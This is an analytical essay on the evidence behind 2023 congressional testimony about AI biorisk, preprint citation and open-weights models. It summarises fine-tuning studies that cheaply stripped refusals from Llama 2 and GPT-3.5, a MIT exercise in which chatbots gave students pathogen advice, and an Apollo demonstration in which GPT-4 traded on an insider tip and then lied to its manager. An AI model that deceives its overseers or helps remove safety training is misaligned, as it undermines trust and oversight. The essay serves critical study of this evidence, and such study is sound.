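Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and withheld most of what another researcher would want. It did not name the experts or say how many there were. It mentioned "quantitative evaluations" but gave no scores, and it did not say which areas were worrying or how much better the larger models did.

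Semafor reported in November that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, for the 150 hours of testing. In December, Casagrande (2023) filed *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* with one of the closed Senate forums. He wrote that his team had prepared several dozen questions covering every stage of a weapons project and asked each one at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models answered almost all the questions correctly at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

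Gryphon's team also tested versions of the models that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. They asked them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the versions simulating older models did significantly worse. This is the best public support for the extrapolation that Amodei gave the Senate, although Gryphon had by then worked with several developers and the statement does not make clear which models the team tested. The tests covered about a year of progress, and the forecast extended the trend by another two or three years.

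Casagrande acknowledged that the red teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source for it than a search engine or a library. He called the lack of sufficiently large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". A smaller experiment with RAND had compared teams with and without a model, and he described its results as preliminary.

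### Whether Anthropic was right to withhold the results

The security reasons for secrecy apply to more than step-by-step instructions. A list of the steps where most people fail would show an attacker what to work on, and even a table of a chatbot's scores by topic might show an attacker where to trust it and where to look for a human expert.

Publication could also expose other companies' models before those companies had fixed them. Amodei said Anthropic was trying out a process for telling other developers what it had found. Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report dangerous failures, and Amodei said yes. He added that Anthropic's process was "less about reporting to the public, more about making the other companies aware".

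Because the study was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's claim was right. In the essay *Propaganda or Science*, an anonymous blogger known as 1a3orn examined the biological evidence in a policy paper on banning powerful open models. The blogger rated Anthropic's statements the best of that evidence but objected that they rested on data "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". This was slightly overstated, since Gryphon's staff had done much of the testing and Anthropic had briefed some officials. But Gryphon was working for Anthropic, and the officials had heard the company's own presentation. When Semafor asked about the findings in November, Anthropic declined to comment further.

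People who cannot examine the data tend to judge the company instead. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, reminded Amodei that he had helped write OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding the earlier model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. Patel said it now seemed "laughable" that GPT-2 could have done anything bad. Amodei replied that the announcement had called the decision an experiment and that researchers now had far more evidence. He also acknowledged that readers judge whether a group is an organization that "produces a lot of hype or that has credibility". The senators did not bring up GPT-2, though it was an obvious test of how well earlier warnings had held up.

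Anthropic could have disclosed more without publishing instructions for misuse. Casagrande's December statement gave the approximate number of questions, the number of repetitions and the direction of the trend, which would also have been useful to senators in July. The committee could also have asked a government scientist with a security clearance to read the full results and report whether they supported the testimony. Anthropic would have had trouble objecting in principle, since its own post called for impartial third parties to run national security tests.

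The security argument also does not apply to the largest gap, the lack of a proper comparison between people with a chatbot and people with a search engine. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet run one, and it could have told the senators so without endangering anyone.

### The questions to Amodei

Hawley began with Anthropic's ownership, asking how much Google had invested and why the deal had not been public when it happened. Amodei said he could not speak for Google, but that the money came with a commitment to spend on Google's cloud computing and that Google controlled no seats on Anthropic's board. Hawley then asked about plans to build Claude into Google's search engine, and Amodei would say only that this was "not occurring at the present time".

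These questions about motive were useful, but Hawley did not apply them to the biology study. He could have asked whether Google would benefit from the testing rules Amodei was recommending.

In his second round of questions, Hawley took up Amodei's recommendation to secure the chip supply chain. He asked where companies made most of the chips and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some point. He then used his forecast to argue for building factories faster, because the "very scary applications" were two to three years away but moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven. Amodei had argued in his written testimony that keeping the American lead would leave room for strict safety rules at home. That may connect the chip supply to preventing misuse, but a factory in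 the United States would not in itself stop anyone from misusing a chatbot. Hawley agreed about the supply chain and did not ask about the forecast.

Blumenthal's question in the second round was closer to the study but concerned a different danger. Amodei had described people using AI to make a weapon, while Blumenthal spoke of "superhuman AI" that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own" and asked whether countermeasures were possible. Amodei did not point out the difference. He said that biological risks were two to three years away and that truly autonomous models would take longer. He also said that the government first had to be able to measure the risk, or any regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

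The only question about how Anthropic had done the study came near the end of the hearing. Blumenthal recalled that the company had worked with world-class experts over many months, and said he thought Amodei had mentioned another, unnamed company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task". He asked whether a law should require testers to have certain qualifications. Amodei said he was "spiritually" very much in agreement but did not want to single out any company. He said the key in biology had been to use world experts and concentrate on a few things. Other subjects might need a different approach, so he wanted rules that could change as people learned which tests worked.

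Blumenthal was right that testers need expertise, since a student might not notice a subtle error in a model's answer. But Amodei was warning that AI would help people who lacked training. An expert knows what to ask and can recognize a good answer, so an expert's success with a chatbot does not show that a beginner would succeed. To find that out, researchers would need to run a controlled test on less experienced people, perhaps graduate students, and have experts grade the results.

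Nobody at the hearing asked for the study's data, a control group or an outside check. Amy Klobuchar asked why independent researchers needed access to social media companies' data, and Yoshua Bengio answered that academics without commercial ties were a good yardstick. Amodei recommended that third parties and government experts test future models before release, but no senator proposed that they start by checking the results he had just described.

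Blumenthal said that he might send written questions, but neither the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing nor the printed volume lists any. A senator may have asked privately, or accepted the briefing, without leaving a public record. John Kennedy, whose written questions had brought OpenAI's system card into the record of the May hearing, was a member of this subcommittee but did not attend in July.

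### What became of the hedges in the press

Reuters and Fox News both based their coverage of Amodei's warning on what he said aloud. In the Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz quoted him as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but left out the words that followed, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". She also quoted him as saying that AI, by enabling "many more actors" to mount biological attacks, posed "a grave threat" to national security. That second sentence is not in the official transcript. It joins the end of his forecast to the start of his next sentence and leaves out the words about extrapolation and substantial risk.

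Bartz also made part of the claim more reassuring. She wrote that, according to Amodei, AI was "not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon", but he had testified that current models could already help with some of the steps. She called the danger "medium-term" without explaining that he meant two to three years.

Fox News ran a more alarming headline, but the article itself was more accurate. Kasperowicz (2023), in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, kept the phrases "incompletely and unreliably" and "nascent signs of danger", and quoted the whole sentence containing the forecast. He also repeated that officials had found the results disquieting. He didn't mention the condition about guardrails, but Amodei had left it out of his speech too.

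| Qualification | Written testimony | Spoken statement | Reuters | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current models help "incompletely and unreliably" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The danger is an extrapolation over two to three years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is a "substantial risk", not a certainty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It depends on a lack of adequate safeguards | Yes | No | No | No |

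Neither article mentioned that Anthropic had not published the study. Reuters said the company had worked with biosecurity experts, and Fox quoted Amodei's description of an "intensive study". Readers of either article could have assumed that other scientists could look up the results.

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post meant for people who followed AI risk closely, also left out Amodei's hedge about reliability. It reproduced his statement that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, replaced "albeit incompletely and unreliably" with an ellipsis, and continued with the forecast.

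## July 2023: papers posted weeks earlier in the academic witnesses' testimony

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified alongside Amodei on 25 July, relied mostly on sources that a senator's staff could look up. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) linked to seven papers that researchers had posted on arXiv, a public preprint server, between March and July of that year. He did not say they were preprints, and he attached the links to phrases in the text instead of listing his sources in notes, so anyone reading a printed copy could easily have missed them.

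Only two of the papers report experiments. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which MIT students questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) reports connecting OpenAI's models to laboratory equipment and having them carry out chemical reactions.

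Two other papers review existing work or argue from it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) compares how different kinds of AI might help someone make a biological weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) surveys how AI might cause a disaster through malicious use, competition between developers, accidents in organizations or loss of control.

The remaining three papers propose policy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring chips to check who is training large models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) recommends safety standards for the most capable models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), which Bengio coauthored, proposes four kinds of international body.

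The table matches each paper to the claim Bengio most likely meant it to support, judging by the order of his links. Where the table gives a range of days, the range covers the whole month in which the paper appeared.

| Paper | Kind | Posted in 2023 | Days before hearing | Claim in the testimony | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Policy | March | 116–146 | Developers should register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | None known |
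| Boiko and colleagues | Experiment | April | 105 | AI is giving more people access to powerful research tools | *Nature*, December 2023 |
| Soice and colleagues | Experiment | June | 25–54 | Non-experts coaxed GPT-4 into advice on designing pandemic pathogens | None known |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Review | June | 25–54 | Researchers have discussed other catastrophic scenarios | None known |
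| Sandbrink | Review | June | 25–54 | AI lowers the barrier to dangerous research and can design weapons as well as medicines | Revised preprint, August 2023 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Policy | July | 24 or fewer | Companies should need licenses for highly capable systems | Revised preprint, November 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | Policy | July | 24 or fewer | The world needs an AI treaty and a United Nations agency | None known |

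Five of the seven were less than eight weeks old. They were also not fully independent of each other or of Bengio, so counting the links would overstate how many separate groups had reached these conclusions. The two July policy papers share five authors. Noam Kolt, a coauthor of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the survey of catastrophic risks, both gave Bengio feedback on his testimony. Sandbrink's review cites and interprets both of the experiments but adds no new data. None of this is improper, and some overlap was hard to avoid because the field was small in mid-2023.

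### The MIT classroom exercise

The exercise took place in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". The instructors asked students without a scientific background to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They worked in groups for one hour, tried several chatbots and could also use search engines. Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who prepared the 2023 demonstration with unassembled ingredients for a pathogen, co-wrote the paper.

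Soice and colleagues reported that, within the hour, the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained in general terms how to produce them. The chatbots also pointed the students to materials and laboratory instructions, and suggested that anyone without the skills could hire outside help.

The exercise had no control group of similar students using only a search engine, and the students with chatbots could also search the web, so it could not separate the two sources of help. Sandbrink, who cited the exercise as an example of what chatbots could do, wrote that how much better they were than search engines at teaching such topics remained an open question. Nobody attempted laboratory work, so the exercise did not test whether a person who followed the advice would have succeeded.

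The paper still predicted that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with almost no laboratory experience. An hour of questions and answers is weak support for a prediction about what untrained people could do in a laboratory. The prediction also depends on someone first establishing which agents could cause a pandemic, a condition that neither Bengio nor Russell mentioned to the senators.

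Bengio wrote that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving "advice to design pandemic-grade pathogens". This is mostly accurate. The non-experts were students, and the chatbots did give them advice, but GPT-4 was only one of several they used.

The word "design" is a bigger problem, because the chatbots named pathogens that scientists already knew about and discussed how to obtain them. Designing a new pathogen is much harder, and Sandbrink, whose review Bengio cited on the next page, treats it as mainly a task for specialized biological software. A senator who read only Bengio's sentence could have concluded that a chatbot had helped undergraduates design a new pathogen.

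In the second half of the same sentence, Bengio said that non-experts had also coaxed GPT-4 into finding cybersecurity vulnerabilities. He linked this claim to an *Infosecurity Magazine* article about ChatGPT writing malware that changes its own code, which is a different task.

Still, Bengio's argument in that paragraph, that anyone who can type can give an AI system a harmful goal, did not require everything the sentence claimed. It required only that the students asked for dangerous help and got some, whether or not a search engine would have done as well. Russell also quoted the exercise at length, ending with the paper's statement that the training meant to make chatbots refuse such requests was inadequate. A control group matters little for that conclusion too, because the safeguard has failed whenever a model answers a request it is supposed to refuse.

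The later forum post *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* cites the exercise among evaluations finding that AI assistance "can improve human attempts to plan biological attacks". But the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether AI improved the students' performance. The controlled studies that began in late 2023 are a better source of evidence on that question.

### What the other papers could support

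Boiko and colleagues had much firmer evidence, though most of it concerned ordinary chemistry. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to build an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. One part planned the work while others searched the web, read equipment manuals, ran code and controlled a robot that handles liquids. When the researchers asked for two standard reactions, the agent looked up the conditions, chose the chemicals, calculated the volumes and wrote instructions for the robot. It got the name of a heating device wrong, then corrected it after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions yielded the intended products.

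Their test of misuse was far smaller, with only 11 requests involving controlled drugs or chemical weapons. The agent offered a way to make the substance in four cases, or 36%, which they called "alarming on its own". That figure is very imprecise because there were so few requests. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The researchers did not carry out any of these plans, so they did not learn whether the methods worked.

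Another of Bengio's sources was already imprecise about this detail. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the agent was sometimes willing to "outline and execute on viable methods" for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The word "willing" is defensible, since the agent tried to look up how to run the procedures, but nobody had established that the methods were viable.

Sandbrink argued in his review, with many careful caveats, that language models mainly lower the barriers for people with little expertise, while biological design tools, which researchers train on biological data such as protein sequences, mainly increase the harm that skilled groups could do. His evidence about the barriers was the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but may not have understood the difference between a bacterium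 and the toxin it produces. Sandbrink noted that a chatbot readily explains this difference.

Sandbrink took much of this history from a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, but the two disagreed about what the failures implied. She thought that chatbots could not replace practical laboratory knowledge. A chatbot might have rescued Aum's project if its scientist mainly lacked facts, but it would have helped much less if he mainly lacked laboratory skill or an organization that could keep experts working together. Sandbrink called the importance of unwritten knowledge a "crucial open question", which a review could not settle.

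Bengio was more definite. He wrote that using AI as an intentionally harmful tool was "already a possibility with present systems", and gave the example of an AI that designs a biological or chemical weapon for a bad actor. Sandbrink had written that design tools could so far create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions. Anderljung and colleagues, in their November 2023 revision, wrote that the models then in use did "not yet appear to possess" capabilities posing severe risks to public safety. Bengio's statement is consistent with theirs if "harmful" includes disinformation and malware, but his example was a weapon. He was more cautious in his blog post for the day of the hearing, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, where he wrote only that "concerns have been raised" about AI and novel bioweapons.

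Policy papers need a different test, because a proposal can be sensible without any experiment behind it. The main test is whether the witness recommended what the paper recommends, with the same confidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* has a fairly concrete plan. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, developers would keep records that let inspectors verify how they had trained it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect thousands of them. The paper presents this as a list of technical problems to be solved. It showed that enforcement was conceivable, but the technology that a law would have relied on did not yet exist in 2023.

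The largest gap between testimony and source involves a paper that Bengio helped write. He told the senators that a treaty and a supporting United Nations agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, "are necessary". Ho and colleagues had written that international institutions "may have an important role to play", and that important questions remained about whether their four models would work. They doubted, for example, that an international organization could set standards as fast as AI was changing or persuade countries to join. Bengio could hold a stronger opinion than his coauthors, but the paper he linked to did not support it.

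### Russell's theory and history

Russell drew on much older material. The 44 numbered notes in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) cite sources including books, conference papers, newspaper articles and a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. Only three notes cite arXiv preprints from 2023, including the MIT exercise and a paper Russell wrote with a colleague.

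His main argument was theoretical. Engineers build machines to achieve objectives that people give them, but people are bad at specifying objectives completely, as King Midas was when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A more capable machine will pursue a badly specified objective more effectively. It may also deceive people, prevent them from interfering or acquire resources, because these steps help with almost any objective. The argument did not depend on what models could do in July 2023, so new test results could not quickly make it obsolete.

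But the argument applies to language models only if they have objectives, and Russell acknowledged that nobody knew what those might be. He reasoned that because models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or court someone, models may pick up such goals. His main example was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. The transcript is consistent with a goal, but also with a program continuing a love scene once it had started one, so it supports little more than Russell's claim that models "may be forming their own objectives".

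Russell used history to argue against complacency. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is good evidence that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but poor evidence of how often this happens, since Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong. His testimony also includes a case of slow progress, which supports the opposite view. A self-driving Mercedes drove on the autobahn in 1987, and 36 years later most people still drove themselves.

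Russell's best experiment came from his own research group, which found that a legal but unusual style of play let an average player beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. Reviewers had accepted the paper for a major machine-learning conference, and anyone with the program could try the method. The result supported his claim that apparently superhuman systems can have serious weaknesses. It is less relevant to loss of control, and might even reassure someone worried about an unbeatable machine.

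Both professors also cited a 2022 article in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues adapted drug-discovery software to search for poisons. Russell quoted the article with several omissions, and the result reads as though the software had generated 40,000 molecules that were all predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues described the list as including both known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be at least as deadly. Peer review of the article did not prevent Russell's exaggeration, which arose when he shortened the quotation.

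### Bengio's December statement on deception

On 6 December, Bengio returned to loss of control in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for one of the closed AI Insight Forums. He wrote that powerful AI systems with undesirable goals could use strategies such as copying themselves and deceiving people. For deception, he linked to a survey posted in August and a report from the month before by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for such behavior.

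In Apollo's demonstration, GPT-4 played a stock trader at an imaginary company that was under pressure to make money. It received an insider tip and was told that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway and then, without having been told to lie, gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

Bengio claimed that AI systems could deceive people in pursuit of a goal, and the demonstration showed one doing so, which made it a closer fit than the MIT exercise had been in July. It could not show how often models would do this outside a scenario designed to elicit it, or that GPT-4 had any goal that lasted beyond the conversation. Bengio himself wrote that there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers "that have not been reproduced in a lab and studied empirically".

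In the same sentence, though, he wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". That claim depends heavily on which work he had in mind. When he wrote that many leading AI academics had pointed out these problems, he linked to an October preprint on which he was the lead author. The preprint did have many distinguished coauthors, and *Science* published a version in May 2024. The survey of deception also passed review and appeared in the journal *Patterns* that month.

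### Whether witnesses should cite new preprints

The best reason to cite preprints to Congress in 2023 was the lack of other evidence. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, 19 weeks before the hearing. Boiko and colleagues finished their manuscript four weeks after the release, and *Nature* did not publish the reviewed version until December. Senators who insisted on peer review would have had to rely almost entirely on companies' claims about the newest models they were selling. Preprints could at least be checked. A staff member could have found the gap between "design" and what the MIT students did by reading one abstract. Nobody outside Anthropic could check its study in the same way.

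Waiting for peer review would also have fixed only some of the papers' problems. The *Nature* version of the chemistry paper dropped the word "emergent" from its title and covered six tasks instead of three examples, but its basic finding was the same. Reviewers might have forced a softer conclusion in the paper on the MIT exercise, but nobody could have added a control group after the course was over.

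One objection to citing preprints is that they change. Bengio's links did not specify a version, so they lead to the latest one. Sandbrink revised his review 11 days before the hearing and again 11 days after it, so anyone who follows the link today will find a later text than the one Bengio relied on. Revision does not reliably remove mistakes either, since the November version of *Frontier AI Regulation* still described the untested chemical methods as viable.

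A more serious objection is that senators had no practical way to judge how strong each paper was as evidence. The links to a one-hour class, a working chemistry robot and a proposal for a United Nations agency all looked the same, and a professor with a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, had vouched for each of them. Specialists who followed the field could roughly judge the papers' strength, but most members of Congress could not, and peer review would have been a crude substitute for that knowledge.

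On balance, Bengio was right to cite new work, but he should have described it more carefully. For the MIT exercise, he needed only to add that it was a recent preprint about one class and that nobody had compared the chatbots with a search engine. Gary Marcus had done part of this in May, when he volunteered that a preprint he cited had not yet been reviewed.

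## June 2023 to 2024: claims about open-weights models and removable safeguards

The preprints that Bengio cited in July 2023 were already available. Witnesses that summer also warned that companies were giving away AI models whose safeguards were hard to secure, but most of these warnings came before the main experiments on Meta's downloadable model Llama 2, which appeared in October.

### Why public weights change the argument

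A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models on servers they controlled, and customers used the models by sending requests to those servers. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, which made it an open-weights model. Witnesses usually called such models "open source", although developers often release the weights without the training data.

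A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask for, block requests, close accounts and correct the model when someone finds a fault. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The user's requests never reach the developer, there is no account to close, and the developer can't recall the copies people already have or fix them by releasing a corrected version.

Public weights also make refusals easier to undo. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, which is expensive and gives the model most of its knowledge. They then use a much smaller amount of training to teach it to answer helpfully and refuse certain requests, which leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can train the model further to comply with those requests, and this costs little because the developer has already paid for the earlier training.

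To establish that a particular open-weights model is dangerous, a critic of open release has to show both that people can remove its safeguards and that the model then adds danger beyond what search engines, textbooks and other available tools already provide. In 2023, people often presented evidence for one of these claims as if it proved both.

### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the original LLaMA model. Meta had released it that February to researchers it approved, but within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. The letter is on the U.S. Senate website.

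The senators offered one direct comparison of safeguards. When asked to write a note from a supposed son who needed money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The senators said LLaMA would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. But Meta had not trained the original LLaMA as a chatbot that refuses requests, so it had few safeguards to remove. The comparison also showed little added danger, because swindlers can write such notes without help.

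The senators' examples of actual misuse were mild. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and then taken the chatbot offline. The senators attributed its removal to incorrect information and troubling responses, but the headline of the article in their footnote also mentions rising costs.

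The senators made a clearer mistake with a statistic about Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They wrote that pornographic fakes of real people feature women "96% of the time", but according to the headline of the article they cited, 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. They could have made their point about sexual images of women without the number.

The letter does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It fairly describes the benefits of openness, including outside testing and competition with the largest companies, and acknowledges that people had misused ChatGPT, a closed model, to create malware and commit fraud. The senators argued that a company can respond to abuse more effectively when it runs the service centrally.

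The questions in the senators' letter were stronger than the evidence it cited. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what risk assessment it had done before the release, whether it had considered giving researchers access without sharing the weights, and when it would consider a model too capable to publish. Meta could have answered these questions from its own files, and the senators gave it nine days to respond. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed a commitment to open science, and that experts called the letter a threat to the open-source AI community.

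### Delangue and Matheny before the House

Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argued to the House Science Committee on 22 June that openness let small companies compete and helped academics and civil society check what large companies were doing. He had a commercial interest in the subject. He said users had shared more than 200,000 open models on Hugging Face's website, 5,000 of them in the previous week.

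As evidence of safety, he cited Bloom, an open model that Stanford researchers had rated the most compliant with the European Union's planned AI law. Models scored higher if their developers disclosed more about how they had built them, so the rating showed little about what someone could do with Bloom after downloading it.

Brian Babin, a Republican, asked how the country could keep basic AI research open without endangering national security. Matheny, one of the witnesses, recommended red teaming the largest models before publishing them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". He named cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation as possible misuses, and said people were only beginning to learn about them. Delangue replied that secrecy slowed the United States more than it slowed China, but he gave no figures.

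Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, questioned Delangue about the economics of open source. Lieu said he generally supported it but asked how America could lead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue answered that open research had created the American lead, and noted that the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that researchers had described in a published paper. Lieu said he had no objection to open research.

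Lieu was right to separate publishing research from releasing model weights. A rival working from a paper still has to collect data, buy computing time and train a model, but one who downloads the weights already has a trained model. Most of Delangue's historical examples were papers and programming tools, so they are stronger evidence for publishing research than for publishing every model.

Delangue and Matheny may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Delangue was mostly describing small, specialized models, and he listed staged releases among his company's safeguards. Matheny wanted tests only for the largest models. Nobody asked either of them whether a user could undo a model's refusals.

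### The July hearing

Bengio raised the subject on 25 July while answering a question about elections. He said that training a large model from scratch might cost $100 million, but that someone could take one a company had made public and, for very little money, tune it to behave like an internet troll. "I don't know how to fix this," he told the senators. When Blumenthal asked for solutions, Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, which was practical because so few companies could make them.

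There was already reasonable evidence that retraining was cheap. In March 2023, the Stanford team reported that it had made Alpaca from the smallest LLaMA model for less than $600. The team trained the model to follow instructions, not to produce harmful output, but the technique is much the same for both.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal's question about Meta's releases led to a fuller discussion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Amodei said that small and medium-sized open models were fine, and that the risks of even the largest ones released so far were "relatively limited". He wasn't sure he objected to those, but he worried that developers would keep releasing larger models until they reached "a very dangerous place".

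He then explained to the senators how a developer loses control of a model after an uncontrolled release. This claim needs no experimental evidence, because people who download a model have their own copy. He also said that it might be possible to release a model with guardrails that were harder to circumvent, but that this was a much harder problem and the advocates of open release should have to solve it. He cited no experiments on how easily people can defeat guardrails, though that question requires them.

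Amodei's company sold access to a closed model and stood to gain from limits on free competitors, none of which had a representative on the panel. Still, his statement that existing releases posed limited risk went against that interest and was close to the position of Meta, which had announced Llama 2 the week before. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist, as Fortune (2023) reported.

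The other two witnesses used nuclear comparisons. Bengio repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. He argued that such a company should be liable for what buyers did, and the example works well for that purpose. But everyone already knows that uranium can make a bomb, and the comparison assumes that an open model could also add much to an attacker's abilities, which was the point in dispute.

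Blumenthal gave the most concrete example, a version of Stable Diffusion that a group had modified specifically to produce sexual images of people without their consent. This was an actual harm from an altered open model, though not a catastrophic one.

When the same subcommittee met again on 12 September, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave senators a reason to doubt that controls would work. He said that AI methods were already widely published and that people could send software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. The difficulty of containing AI was also why Amodei thought a release deserved so much care beforehand.

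### Tristan Harris and Zuckerberg behind closed doors

The best-known claim about Llama 2 came the next day, 13 September, at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. The exchange was private and not under oath. More than two-thirds of senators attended, according to Maine's Press Herald, but they could not ask questions during the morning session, which Elizabeth Warren complained about to reporters. Fortune (2023) reported that each participant had three minutes to speak.

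Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for regulation of social media and AI, said his team had removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 in a few hours for $800. He said the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon when prompted. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Press Herald attributed his reply to two people who spoke anonymously, and Meta declined to comment.

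Accounts of the exchange differ. Two senators who were present told a reporter that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had said a guide was on YouTube. Harris reportedly answered that no such guide came up there, and that Llama 2 gave more detail than any video would. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* describes Zuckerberg finding the information with a Google search while the room laughed, but it deserves the least weight because it is a partly machine-written summary of a Politico report. The public has no transcript to settle what each man said, only press accounts and some prepared remarks. In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

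In every account, Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about different things. Harris's $800 figure was evidence that people could remove the safeguards, and no account reports that Zuckerberg disputed it. Zuckerberg answered that the model added nothing to what was already available. Harris's test, as reported, could not show otherwise because it did not compare the model with a search engine.

The instructions Llama 2 gave may also have been poor. In July, Amodei had called such help incomplete and unreliable, and Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models. Its instructions were therefore probably either incomplete or compiled from facts that people could find elsewhere. A compilation might still help someone who is bad at research, so Zuckerberg's reply was not conclusive either.

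### The experiments of October 2023

Researchers published tests of safeguard removal within weeks of the forum. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), posted on 4 October, reported that about an hour of further training on one processor could make Llama 2 and several other open models comply with harmful requests without losing their ordinary abilities.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) appeared the next day. It confirmed the problem in Llama 2 and also found it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt through a paid service. The researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than 20 cents. Even customers who trained the model on harmless material could weaken its refusals by accident. The result complicated the case against open weights, because keeping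 the weights private had not prevented the tampering, although OpenAI could still screen customers' training material or withdraw the service.

Two more preprints followed on 31 October. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest version of Llama 2 to undo its safety training. The fine-tuned model then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests on two standard tests, and its general performance hardly changed. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result on a smaller version at a similar cost. These costs suggest that Harris's figure of $800 was, if anything, too high.

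| Claim made to members of Congress | Date in 2023 | Published test by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Users can cheaply retrain a public model | 25 July | Alpaca, in March, for a harmless purpose |
| Guardrails on a released model are hard to secure | 25 July | None known for Llama 2, then a week old |
| $800 and a few hours remove Llama 2's safeguards | 13 September | None known; the first came three weeks later |
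| Llama 2 without safeguards gives useful help with a biological weapon | 13 September | None known with a control group |

Amodei and Harris were right about the safeguards before the evidence was public. Senators could not have known that at the time, and Harris would have helped them by submitting a written account of his test that left out the dangerous details. The October preprints show that such an account was possible, because they report costs and refusal rates, which are enough to judge the claim.

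These experiments mostly measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answers about weapons were correct or gave anyone uplift.

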